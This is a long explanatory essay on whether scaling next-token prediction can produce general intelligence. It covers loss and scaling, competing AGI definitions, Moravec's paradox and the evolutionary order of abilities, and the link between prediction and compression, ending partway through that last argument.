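# Whether scaling language models on text can produce general intelligence, and how this differs from the evolutionary route

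## Next-token prediction, scaling and what counts as general intelligence

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn by predicting text. Since about 2020, developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means making them bigger and training them on more data with more computing power. Some researchers expect scaling to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with something like the range of human mental ability. Others think text is the wrong place to begin, since animals could see, move and pursue goals long before any of them could speak. They disagree partly about evidence and partly about terms, because "general intelligence" has several definitions and "scaling language models" covers several ways of training.

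### How a language model learns

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training starts. The list for OpenAI's gpt-oss models has 201,088 tokens. OpenAI builds it with byte pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together, so a common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several.

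The model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions of these or more. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token on the list, and these probabilities add up to one. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the text comes from a very large collection, so the next token is already known and nobody has to label anything. A passage of 1,001 tokens supplies 1,000 predictions to practice on, one for each token after the first.

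The score on these exercises is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, and the loss on a text is the average over all its tokens. Researchers also call the average loss "cross-entropy" or "log-perplexity".

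Suppose the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25. The loss on the word is −ln(0.25), or 1.39 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. After more training, the probability rises to 0.5 and the loss falls to −ln(0.5), or 0.69 nats. Each doubling of the probability lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, whether from 0.25 to 0.5 or from 0.001 to 0.002. A loss of 1.39 nats is equivalent to an even choice among four tokens, and 0.69 nats to an even choice between two. A model that assigned equal probability to all 201,088 tokens would have a loss of about 12.2 nats. A loss of zero would require certainty about every token, which is not possible with ordinary text, since the sentence could also have ended in "coffee".

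A long series of small corrections to the weights raises the probability of "chocolate" from 0.25 to 0.5. After each batch of passages, the training program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is called gradient descent. One step barely changes the probability of "chocolate", and any increase comes from the probabilities of other tokens. The model uses the same weights for every other passage, so a correction tends to last only if it does not raise the loss on those passages by more than it lowers it on this one. Fitted formulas called scaling laws relate the resulting loss to the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power.

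The loss measures only how well a model predicts the next token. Raschka points out that it does not measure success at tasks, although lower loss has tended to come with better task performance. Concluding from a falling loss that a model is becoming generally intelligent requires a further argument.

After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it is given. If someone types a question, it may answer, or it may write four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. They typically train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and they reward the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from rewards. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a survey of the dispute in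 the magazine Transformer, compares reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to a practice gym. The model attempts tasks with clear right answers, such as programming problems or proofs, and a program checks the results. Successful attempts earn a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar attempts more likely.

Reinforcement learning changes what counts as a correct output. In pretraining, the correct token is the one in the text, whereas in reinforcement learning any sequence that passes the check is correct, even one that nobody has ever written. In a recent example of combining the two, Microsoft AI (2026) built the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 by scaling up pretraining and then running reinforcement learning for many thousands of steps. Raschka suggests that, roughly, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. The software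 around the model then lets it apply that knowledge. How much each stage contributes is disputed. The weights usually stay fixed once training ends, so a conversation with a user does not change them.

### What "general intelligence" could mean

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* reported the remark alongside the company's definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition is based on economic results, while three definitions from the research literature have little to do with economics and differ considerably from one another.

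*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The test covers ten areas worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storage of new long-term memories, retrieval of old ones, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories. The framework deliberately excludes movement and touch because it measures mental abilities, not the quality of a system's "actuators or sensors". It also excludes economic value, on the grounds that the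 iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and they warn that a total score can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, adds that the Hendrycks definition does not settle whether performing when prompted is enough or the system must also act on its own.

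*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how many it has. This efficiency is measured over some range of tasks, relative to the system's built-in knowledge, the amount of experience it received, and how far the new tasks differ from what it has met. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. Chollet argues that we can reasonably infer intelligence from a person's skill at chess, because learning to play well takes general ability. The inference fails for a machine, because its designers can give it as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. People also have built-in knowledge, including basic assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and space, which Chollet attributes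 to evolution. The puzzles in his benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), are meant to require no knowledge beyond these assumptions.

Under Chollet's definition, a trained language model with frozen weights is a "skill program", and the intelligent system is the training procedure that produced it. But a released model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so one could argue that it should be tested as a learner itself. These two approaches can give very different assessments of intelligence, since the training procedure used trillions of tokens and the prompt may contain three examples.

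The oldest of the three definitions is also the most abstract. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled down dozens of earlier definitions to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their set-up, an agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and sends back actions. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Its intelligence is then

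Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and μ an environment. V is the total reward that the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most, but there is no upper limit on complexity. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score, because it earns almost nothing outside chess. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher. Nobody can calculate the number exactly, because K is not computable, and the formula contains no threshold above which an agent becomes "general". Chollet objects to the idea of one absolute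 scale and argues that we can only assess intelligence over a stated range of tasks, in practice the human range.

People could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether training on text had produced general intelligence, because they define it differently. For example, a model might learn from text alone, take in and produce only text, have frozen weights, and solve nearly every written problem that people can solve. It would fall short under the breadth definition, scoring at most 70%, because vision and hearing account for 20 of the 100 points and storing new memories for another 10. We don't yet know whether it would meet Chollet's definition, because this description covers what the model can do but not what it needed to acquire those abilities. It might do very well under Legg and Hutter's definition, which doesn't require any particular senses, allows observations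 to be strings of symbols, and doesn't penalize an agent for being trained beforehand.

### Who believes what

"Scaling is enough" can also mean two things. The strict scaling thesis is that next-token prediction on text alone yields general intelligence at sufficient scale. The broad scaling thesis is that text pretraining is the right core, and that known additions such as reinforcement learning, tools and images complete it. The opposing wrong-foundation view is that general intelligence needs a system built first on perception, action or goals, which text cannot supply.

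The strict thesis is hard to attribute to anyone prominent today, and none of the researchers whom Transformer quotes defends it. The thesis is useful mainly because many arguments against language models are really arguments against it.

The leading companies work from something like the broad thesis. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as intended). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, partly agrees. He has said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", but also that there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, is sympathetic too. He thinks human brains may be better mainly at learning what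 matters in the human world, which would leave room for other routes to general intelligence.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known holder of the wrong-foundation view. His remark that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" contradicts only the strict thesis, since the broad one allows for more than scaling. He belongs in the third camp because of what he wants to build at his company, AMI Labs. One system would learn from sights and sounds as well as words, and would predict an abstract summary of what comes next without generating every word or pixel. A second system would act and learn from the consequences. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, rejects the text foundation for a different reason. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build systems that learn from their own experience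 and do not imitate human data at all. The broad thesis also allows for reinforcement learning, but applies it to a model already trained on text, whereas Silver wants it to produce the intelligence in the first place.

Some sceptics fit none of the three. Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs, another former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net that stays full of small holes however densely it is woven. He would still keep language models, but combine them with symbolic reasoning, the rule-based approach of earlier AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research has followed. His view conflicts with the strict thesis but leaves open what he thinks the foundation should be.

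### Leading models do not learn from text alone

The newest models have learned from much more than text, so their abilities don't show that predicting text is enough for general intelligence. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a filing under European Union law, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Astra received some of the audio and video as transcripts, captions or other descriptions, and its output is text. The filing gives only broad ranges, so it is impossible to say how much each kind of data contributed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes a similar mix for an earlier flagship model, with text, code, images, audio and video in the pretraining data, followed by post-training on instructions, reinforcement learning data and human preferences.

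A success by such a model therefore cannot confirm the strict thesis, because the images or the reinforcement learning may have made the difference. It is much more direct evidence for the broad thesis, which roughly describes how these companies build their models. But if a model with all these additions cannot do something, a text-only model of the same size probably could not either, although a defender of the strict thesis can always reply that the scale was too small.

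A direct test would need a large model trained on text alone, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI pretrained its gpt-oss models on a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens but then used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason, so they meet only the first condition.

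## The order in which evolution built intelligence, and the claim that language models reverse it

A model trained on text starts with something that evolution produced very late. For most of the history of life there were only single cells. Animals that could see and move came much later, and people began to write only about 5,000 years ago. People who hold the wrong-foundation view often take this order as a guide to how intelligence has to develop, and some describe language models as evolution run backwards. That description rests on an older argument about which abilities are hard to build.

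### How long each stage took

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks listed the main dates in the history of life to show how long each stage of evolution took. The table converts his dates into shares of the 3.5 billion years since the first cells appeared.

| Stage | Years ago, on Brooks's dates | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| First cells to first vertebrates | 3.5 billion to 550 million | 84% |
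| First vertebrates to first mammals | 550 million to 250 million | 8.6% |
| First mammals to first primates | 250 million to 120 million | 3.7% |
| First primates to forerunners of the great apes | 120 million to 18 million | 2.9% |
| Forerunners of the great apes to humans | 18 million to 2.5 million | 0.4% |
| Humans to writing | 2.5 million to 5,000 | 0.07% |
| Writing to today | 5,000 to 0 | 0.00014% |

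Brooks left out nervous systems, which probably appeared around 600 million years ago, and some of his dates are outdated. Biologists now put the first primates nearer to 65 million years ago than 120 million. His 2.5 million years fits the first members of the human genus, but the oldest known fossils of our own species, Homo sapiens, are about 300,000 years old. These corrections make the late stages even shorter. Primates have existed for about 2% of the history of life, and Homo sapiens for less than 0.01%. Sight is much older, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li dates it to about 540 million years ago in *Time to look beyond language models*.

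When language began is far less certain, because the first languages left no fossils. Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025), in *What enables human language?*, describe an older consensus that language appeared only in our species, within the last 50,000 to 150,000 years. They consider an origin hundreds of thousands of years ago more plausible, and perhaps even millions. Either way, language has existed for a tiny share of the history of life, since 150,000 years is 0.004% of that history and a million years is 0.03%. The date matters more for deciding whether language arrived after human intelligence or developed alongside it.

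### What Moravec and Brooks concluded

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this contrast Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution, in a passage that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology). The sensory and motor parts of the brain, he wrote, hold a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He argued that seeing and walking seem easy because we are all so good at them, and that reasoning "is not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it."

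Moravec had also compared the sizes of nervous systems in his essay *Robots That Rove*. He put slugs and worms at about a thousand nerve cells, the smartest insects at a million, and animals with near-human behaviour at a hundred billion. He estimated that image-forming vision alone needs a billion. Perception therefore seemed to need a lot of hardware, as well as a long time to evolve.

Brooks similarly concluded from his dates that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason must all be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By this essence he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. He thought engineers should start with that ability too. In the AI he was criticizing, programmers wrote down facts and rules as symbols and assumed someone would later connect the symbols to cameras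 and motors. Under his alternative, the "physical grounding hypothesis", a system has to get its knowledge through its own sensors and express its goals through physical action.

His first robot, Allen, had three layers of control. The lowest moved it away from obstacles by treating every sonar echo as a push. The next sent it in a random direction every ten seconds or so, and the top layer steered it towards distant places. The lower layers kept running, so Allen still avoided obstacles while it travelled. A later robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its arm started to move when the wheels stopped turning, without any part of the program sending it a message that a can was in front of it. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers.

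Brooks's group extended such robots by adding new layers without changing the ones that already worked. *Intelligence without Representation*, a 2020 history of Brooks's 1991 paper of the same name, quotes him describing this accumulation as "a very approximate hand waving model of evolution".

Brooks also considered and rejected the opposite reading of the timeline: evolution moved quickly once it had symbols, so perhaps symbols were the key invention and engineers can skip everything before them. He rejected it because robots that ran on symbols performed worse than his own, and because symbols designed without regard to a robot's sensors and motors would not fit them. Language model developers have, in effect, acted on the reading he rejected. His reasons were reasonable evidence about robots in 1990, but they are weak evidence about language models, which learn from data instead of following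 hand-written rules and usually have no body to control.

His robots also did not show that reasoning would follow once perception and action were in place. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a surprising amount of behaviour needs no concepts, but doubted that success with insect-like behaviour showed how to achieve the rest. Pouring tea may need only good perception and control, but making tea for guests also involves working out how many cups and biscuits to bring and whether they will fit on the tray. Someone who hears that a friend has broken his legs will expect crutches and so can recognize him from a distance. Kirsh argued that such abilities require concepts, which let a creature think about absent things and imagined alternatives and vastly increase what it can do. If he is right, the short last stage of evolution included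 a very large step that adding more reflexes might never have achieved.

### Does time measure difficulty?

Most of the time in Brooks's list has little to do with perception or movement as animals have them. About 83% of the history of life passed before there were any nervous systems. During that time evolution produced photosynthesis, complex cells and many-celled bodies. Some single cells can sense chemicals and swim towards food, but this is much simpler than seeing a predator and running. A fairer comparison starts with the first nervous systems, which gives perception and movement about 600 million years, still far longer than the perhaps one million years for language.

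But natural selection improves only what affects survival and reproduction, so time alone is not enough. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that basic communication is very old, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. He suggests that communicating well brings little advantage when the rest of the species does it badly, so selection barely improved the skill until human culture took off. Erdil therefore expects an ability to be hard for AI if it is old and improving it was very valuable. Vision and movement meet both conditions. He adds that an ability looks easy when long selection has made people similarly good at it, whereas one mathematician can be ten times as productive as another.

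A reader objected that Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players are also far better than everyone else. Another replied that selection acted on walking and running, not on gymnastics. Erdil's version is more plausible than one based on age alone, but harder to check, because we cannot directly measure how strongly selection acted on each ability over hundreds of millions of years.

Evolution also did a different job from training. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, so genes cannot specify these connections one by one. Erdil concludes that genes set the brain's general design, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and that each brain learns the rest within its lifetime. On this account, the long ages before language went into producing a good learner, so we cannot infer from their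 length how long an artificial learner with plenty of data would need to acquire the same skills.

Computer vision is a partial test of Moravec's paradox. Narayanan notes that people used to cite it as an example of the paradox but stopped after about 2012, when object recognition improved dramatically. The main scientific ideas behind this improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but researchers had only recently begun to run neural networks on graphics chips. Recognizing objects is only part of seeing, so this case does not refute Moravec, but it does show that machines can improve quickly at an ability that evolved hundreds of millions of years ago once the hardware is good enough.

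More broadly, Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would sample from all tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for computers. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for computers, such as playing soccer, or the reverse, such as searching the web. They rarely mention tasks that are easy for both, such as judging the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those out creates an inverse relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for computers, even if none exists across all tasks.

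Brooks thought that reason was simple once perception and action existed, and Moravec thought that reasoning worked only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supported it. On these views, the short final stage is evidence that reasoning was a small addition to an ape's brain, but it gives no reason to expect reasoning to be easy for a machine that lacks everything the ape had. Narayanan suspects that there may be no separate skill of "abstract" reasoning that a system could learn without this foundation.

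Language models challenge this part of the argument because, to the extent that they reason well, either the foundation was unnecessary or their training data supplied a substitute for it. Moravec may have believed only that robotics was the practical route to human-level intelligence, not that a body was necessary for it. Gwern's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions written largely by language models, includes a question about which of these he believed.

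### Three versions of the reversal claim

gnowgi, in *The Inversion Thesis*, gives the clearest statement of the reversal claim. Natural intelligence runs "world → body → schema → symbol", where a schema is a practised pattern of perceiving and acting. A language model runs "symbol → model → (toward) world". A child handles cups and learns to attach the word to them. A model learns how "cup" relates to "coffee" and "kitchen", but has never held one. gnowgi does not conclude that language models understand nothing, or that they can never become more like natural intelligence. The essay treats robotics, training on images and reinforcement learning in physical environments as attempts to work back towards the world.

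This contrast combines three claims, about the order in which abilities appear, the order of learning signals, and whether language comes from knowledge of the world or the other way round. Any of these could be true without the others.

The order of abilities is the weakest of them, because AI as a whole did not develop abilities in the reverse of evolution's order. Li notes that sight came before the Cambrian explosion, a great burst of animal evolution, whereas the boom in generative AI began with language. But computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s and beat the world chess champion in 1997. They became good at recognizing objects around 2012, roughly a decade before they could hold a fluent conversation. Vision therefore came before language, as it did in evolution, and movement is the ability most clearly out of place.

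The claim also fits the training of a single model poorly. A text-only model is better described as skipping the earlier stages of evolution than as reversing their order. It picks up grammar, facts and arithmetic from the same text, and it never reaches perception or movement unless developers add something else. Gemini 3 Pro's pretraining data included images, audio and video along with text, so language did not come first for that model.

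A skipped stage could still matter if later abilities depend on it. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) argues that people build complex skills on basic cognitive structures called "core knowledge". It argues that language models lack these structures and so fail to develop robust abilities that carry over to new situations. The paper proposes a way to add core knowledge to future models that learn from more than text, and does not treat the lack as a permanent limit of the architecture. On this view, the missing core knowledge matters more than the order in which a model acquires its abilities.

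The claim of reversal fits the order of learning signals better. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction from the start. Animals later came to learn from pleasure, pain and their senses, and language came last. Children go through a similar sequence. fchaubard's *Modality curriculum* describes a first stage of touching, crawling and putting things in the mouth, then a stage of imitation and make-believe, and finally written language. OpenAI's gpt-oss models learned from text first and from rewards afterwards, with no sensory stage, so models like these do reverse the natural order of language and reward.

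Still, the comparison is imprecise, because an animal does not finish learning from one signal before it starts on the next. A child keeps touching things and learning from rewards while it learns to talk and read, and natural selection never stopped. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to separate training phases in any order, so putting the rewards before the text would not satisfy him. The host of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* summarizes Sutton's position as a call for agents that learn on the fly, as all animals do, with no special training phase.

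The rewards also differ in kind. Hunger matters to an animal because it can starve, whereas developers choose what a model gets rewarded for, as gnowgi emphasizes. Even if these differences matter, the order might not. To find out, researchers would have to give a model the same data and rewards in a different order and see whether the result was better.

The claim that language models reverse the evolutionary order holds up best when it is about whether understanding comes before language or is derived from it. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) that flexible thinking begins well before children can talk, and that it "precedes and grounds language". Mice have no language and brains about a thousand times smaller than ours, but they can work out how to move and handle objects to reach their goals. Children can therefore often attach a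 new word to something they already partly understand, whereas a text-only model has to infer what the world is like from the words.

In *LLMs learn the shadow of the world through language*, Fleuret (2026) calls human language the shadow of the speaker's picture of the world, and a language model's picture of the world "the shadow of its language". The Decoder reports that researchers at Meta and New York University use Plato's cave to make a similar comparison, in which a language model can talk about the shadows on the cave wall but has never seen the objects that cast them.

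This correctly describes where a model trained only on text gets its information. All its information about cups comes from what people have written. The description is less accurate for models also trained on images and video. It is also incomplete for people, since most of us know that Antarctica is cold only because someone told us. Tenenbaum himself credits language with helping people form ideas of things nobody has experienced.

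Whether a system learns language from its knowledge of the world, or learns about the world from language, does not determine how good its knowledge is. Text can provide indirect evidence about the world, much as shadows cast from enough angles can reveal a lot about an object's shape. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* observes that we have long believed that understanding language requires understanding the world, and that the success of next-token prediction has caused confusion about what either one means. We need experiments to find out how much a model can learn about the world from text, because we cannot infer it from the order in which evolution built intelligence.

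### What language models inherit

A language model starts at the last stage of evolution, but it learns from the writing of people who could already see, move and pursue goals. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) calls this material "the iterated output of collective minds". Someone can write "the cup slid off the tray and smashed" because people can see and know what happens to falling cups. A model trained on such sentences gets some of the results of evolution's earlier stages without going through them, much as a student can learn calculus from a textbook without repeating the centuries of mathematics behind it. The length of those stages therefore doesn't prove that a model has to repeat them.

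van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro offer a different comparison. They argue that training a language model is less like learning than like evolution at enormous speed, in an environment made entirely of text. On their account too, "reversal" is the wrong word, because the model has gone through an evolution of its own and has not run ours backwards.

A language model's abilities depend on what people have written down. People record facts, instructions, stories and proofs, but not how they keep their balance, because they do not know how they do it. Moravec himself described sensorimotor knowledge as mostly unconscious. This suggests an explanation of his paradox that does not depend on evolutionary time, at least for systems that learn from text. Such systems do well at reasoning and badly at sensorimotor tasks because people have recorded much more of the knowledge that reasoning requires.

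Erdil thinks that both factors matter, and expects AI to master a task sooner if evolution has done little to optimize it and if there is far more training data than a person could take in over a lifetime. If movement is hard because evolution optimized it for so long, robots should continue to lag even with plenty of recorded movement to train on, but if the main problem is missing data, they should improve quickly once the recordings exist. Object recognition gives some support to the second prediction, since it improved rapidly once researchers had both large collections of labelled photographs and chips fast enough to train on them.

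### Language and human intelligence may have evolved together

The reversal claim usually assumes that evolution produced intelligence before language. That order is clearly right for sight and movement, which are hundreds of millions of years older than language, but it is doubtful for the abilities that set people apart from other apes. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, and chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of ours, according to *Robots That Rove*. If language is as old as Arnon and colleagues think it may be, some of the difference could have evolved while our ancestors were already using an early form of language.

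Arnon and colleagues describe how complex communication and the brains that support it could have driven each other's evolution. As a group's communication becomes more complex, its members benefit more from being able to learn and produce complex signals. Selection then favours brains that are better at this, and those brains can support still more complex communication. Language also becomes more systematic as each generation learns it from the one before, and no infant develops a fully structured language alone. Part of the power of human thought may therefore have come from language, and a machine that starts with language could acquire some of that power directly.

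The same evidence shows how much language depends on older abilities. Damage to the FOXP2 gene disrupts the sequences of mouth and face movements needed for speech. Fish, reptiles, birds and other mammals have similar versions of the gene. Mice given a variant that causes a speech disorder in one human family had trouble learning motor skills, and zebra finches had trouble learning their songs when researchers reduced the gene's activity in part of their brains. Arnon and colleagues stress that no single genetic change is enough to produce vocal learning. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* proposes more broadly that language and foresight both depend on an ability to plan rapid, novel movements.

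In our own lineage, language probably grew out of machinery for movement. This is the best evolutionary evidence for the view that language is the wrong foundation for intelligence. But evolution could only modify animals that already existed, and every intermediate form had to find food and escape predators. Engineers can build a system that does neither, so they may not need to follow the same order.

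## The case that predicting text at scale is enough

The argument for scaling is that people write down what they have seen, worked out and wanted, so a model that predicts their writing very well must have captured much of what led them to write it. Developers know how to improve prediction, mainly by adding data and computing power. On this view, they could reach general intelligence by continuing to do so. The mathematics behind the argument is solid, but it covers only prediction. The claim that better prediction produces general ability depends on evidence.

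### Predicting a text and compressing it

Suppose two people have the same language model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. One way is arithmetic coding. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability under the model. The sender then keeps the actual first token's share, divides it among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. Any number inside the final, very narrow range identifies the whole text. The receiver recovers the text by running the same model and making the same divisions.

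A narrower range takes more digits to specify. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, encoding the word shrinks the range to a quarter of its width and adds 2 bits. At a probability of 0.5, it adds 1 bit. A token with probability p adds about −log₂(p) bits, which is its loss converted from nats to bits (1 bit equals 0.69 nats). Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text.

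In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) measured how well the open Qwen3 models compress news articles from 2026, which appeared too late for the models to have memorized them. gzip, a common compression program, needed 3.03 bits for each byte of text. A Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters needed 0.80, and one with 14 billion needed 0.60. All three did worse on *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a largely invented language, but the larger model still needed only about half as many bits as gzip.

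These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. The size matters because a program with the whole text stored inside it could "compress" the text to almost nothing. The smallest model's weights take up 600 megabytes, while the news sample was only 1 megabyte. Greene estimates that, counting its weights, this model would beat zstd, a newer compression program, only on about 2.9 gigabytes or more of similar text.

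The sender doesn't have to send the weights if sender and receiver start with identical untrained models and train them in step as the text arrives, because both then always have the same weights. The total compressed size is the sum of the losses during training, plus a short program. *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) used a version of this method to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105 million, including the decoder and a small pretrained model to start from. This took second place on a benchmark that has run for more than 20 years. To get such a result, the model has to find regularities in the text as it goes along, since a stored copy of Wikipedia could not produce it.

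### The part of the loss that training can remove

Ordinary text is never fully predictable. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, give the standard way of separating this unavoidable uncertainty from a model's own errors:

loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

P is the true distribution of the text and Q is the model's. H(P) is the entropy, the average loss of a perfect predictor. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss caused by the difference between Q and P. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions match.

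Suppose that people who write "I really like" continue with "chocolate" half the time, "coffee" 30% of the time and "tea" 20% of the time. The entropy of the next word is 1.03 nats. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10 nats. The difference of 0.07 nats is the model's divergence from the true distribution, and training can remove only that part of the loss. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that no code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy.

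The entropy of a given body of text is fixed, so any fall in a model's expected loss brings its probabilities closer to those of whatever produced the text. How much the model must learn to achieve this depends on the text. There are 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, far too many for a model to store every sum, but the rule for adding them is short. A model with a limited number of weights that keeps getting better at predicting these sums will eventually have to learn something like the rule. Supporters of scaling expect the same for everything else people write about.

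Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, illustrated this argument with an imagined detective novel in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a transcript of his conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The novel is long, with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and begins to name the criminal. The next word is the name, and predicting it well requires understanding the plot. Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world". In his view, a network that compresses text well enough learns about the world and the people in it, including their hopes and motives.

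Sutskever had some early evidence. Before the first GPT model, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons came to track whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had labelled the reviews. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he also gave a practical reason for working on prediction, which was that it is hard to define what it means for a network to understand something, but easy to measure and reduce its prediction error.

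The detective novel example shows that near-perfect prediction would require reasoning, but not that training will produce it. A model can lower its loss on the culprit's name by picking the character mentioned most often, by learning that the obvious suspect is usually innocent, or by remembering a review that gave away the ending. These shortcuts work only up to a point, so a model that kept improving on new novels would eventually need a better method. But we can't tell from this argument how low the loss must be before that happens.

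Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) is the best-known early statement of the more general view. GPT-3 had just come out. It was more than ten times larger than any earlier network, and the increase did not bring the diminishing returns many people had expected. Gwern hypothesizes that neural networks given more data and computing power generalize better and gain new abilities as the problems get harder, without needing a new design for each ability.

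Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever at OpenAI, takes a similar position in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He writes that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a compressor or predictor on a very large body of data. His view is close to the broad scaling thesis because it treats reinforcement learning and tools as ways to use what pretraining produced.

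OpenAI published its record of pretraining losses with this statement, and Anthropic published its own two weeks later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. So we cannot tell from loss figures how much of a finished model's ability came from prediction.

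### What the compression theorem proves

Pachocki uses "compressor" and "predictor" interchangeably. Arithmetic coding turns any good predictor into a good compressor, but it was less clear whether the reverse was possible. When researchers built predictors from ordinary compression programs, they performed poorly compared with language models.

Mazor and colleagues proved that prediction and compression are equivalent if the compressor preserves order, meaning that texts in alphabetical order receive codes in the same order. Arithmetic coding has this property. A predictor whose expected loss on a whole text is within δ bits of the best possible can be turned into an order-preserving compressor whose average code length is within δ + 2 bits of the best possible. Conversely, an order-preserving compressor within δ bits of the best yields a predictor within δ bits of the best. The extra 2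 bits are for the entire text, however long it is, so they hardly matter.

Without the condition on order, the equivalence between compression and prediction fails if some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, as modern cryptography assumes. For example, a document might start with a million random-looking digits and end with the short key that generated them. A compressor can read the whole document and store only the key, but a predictor has to start at the beginning, where it can only guess each digit. A program can therefore compress some kinds of data extremely well without containing anything that would help to predict them.

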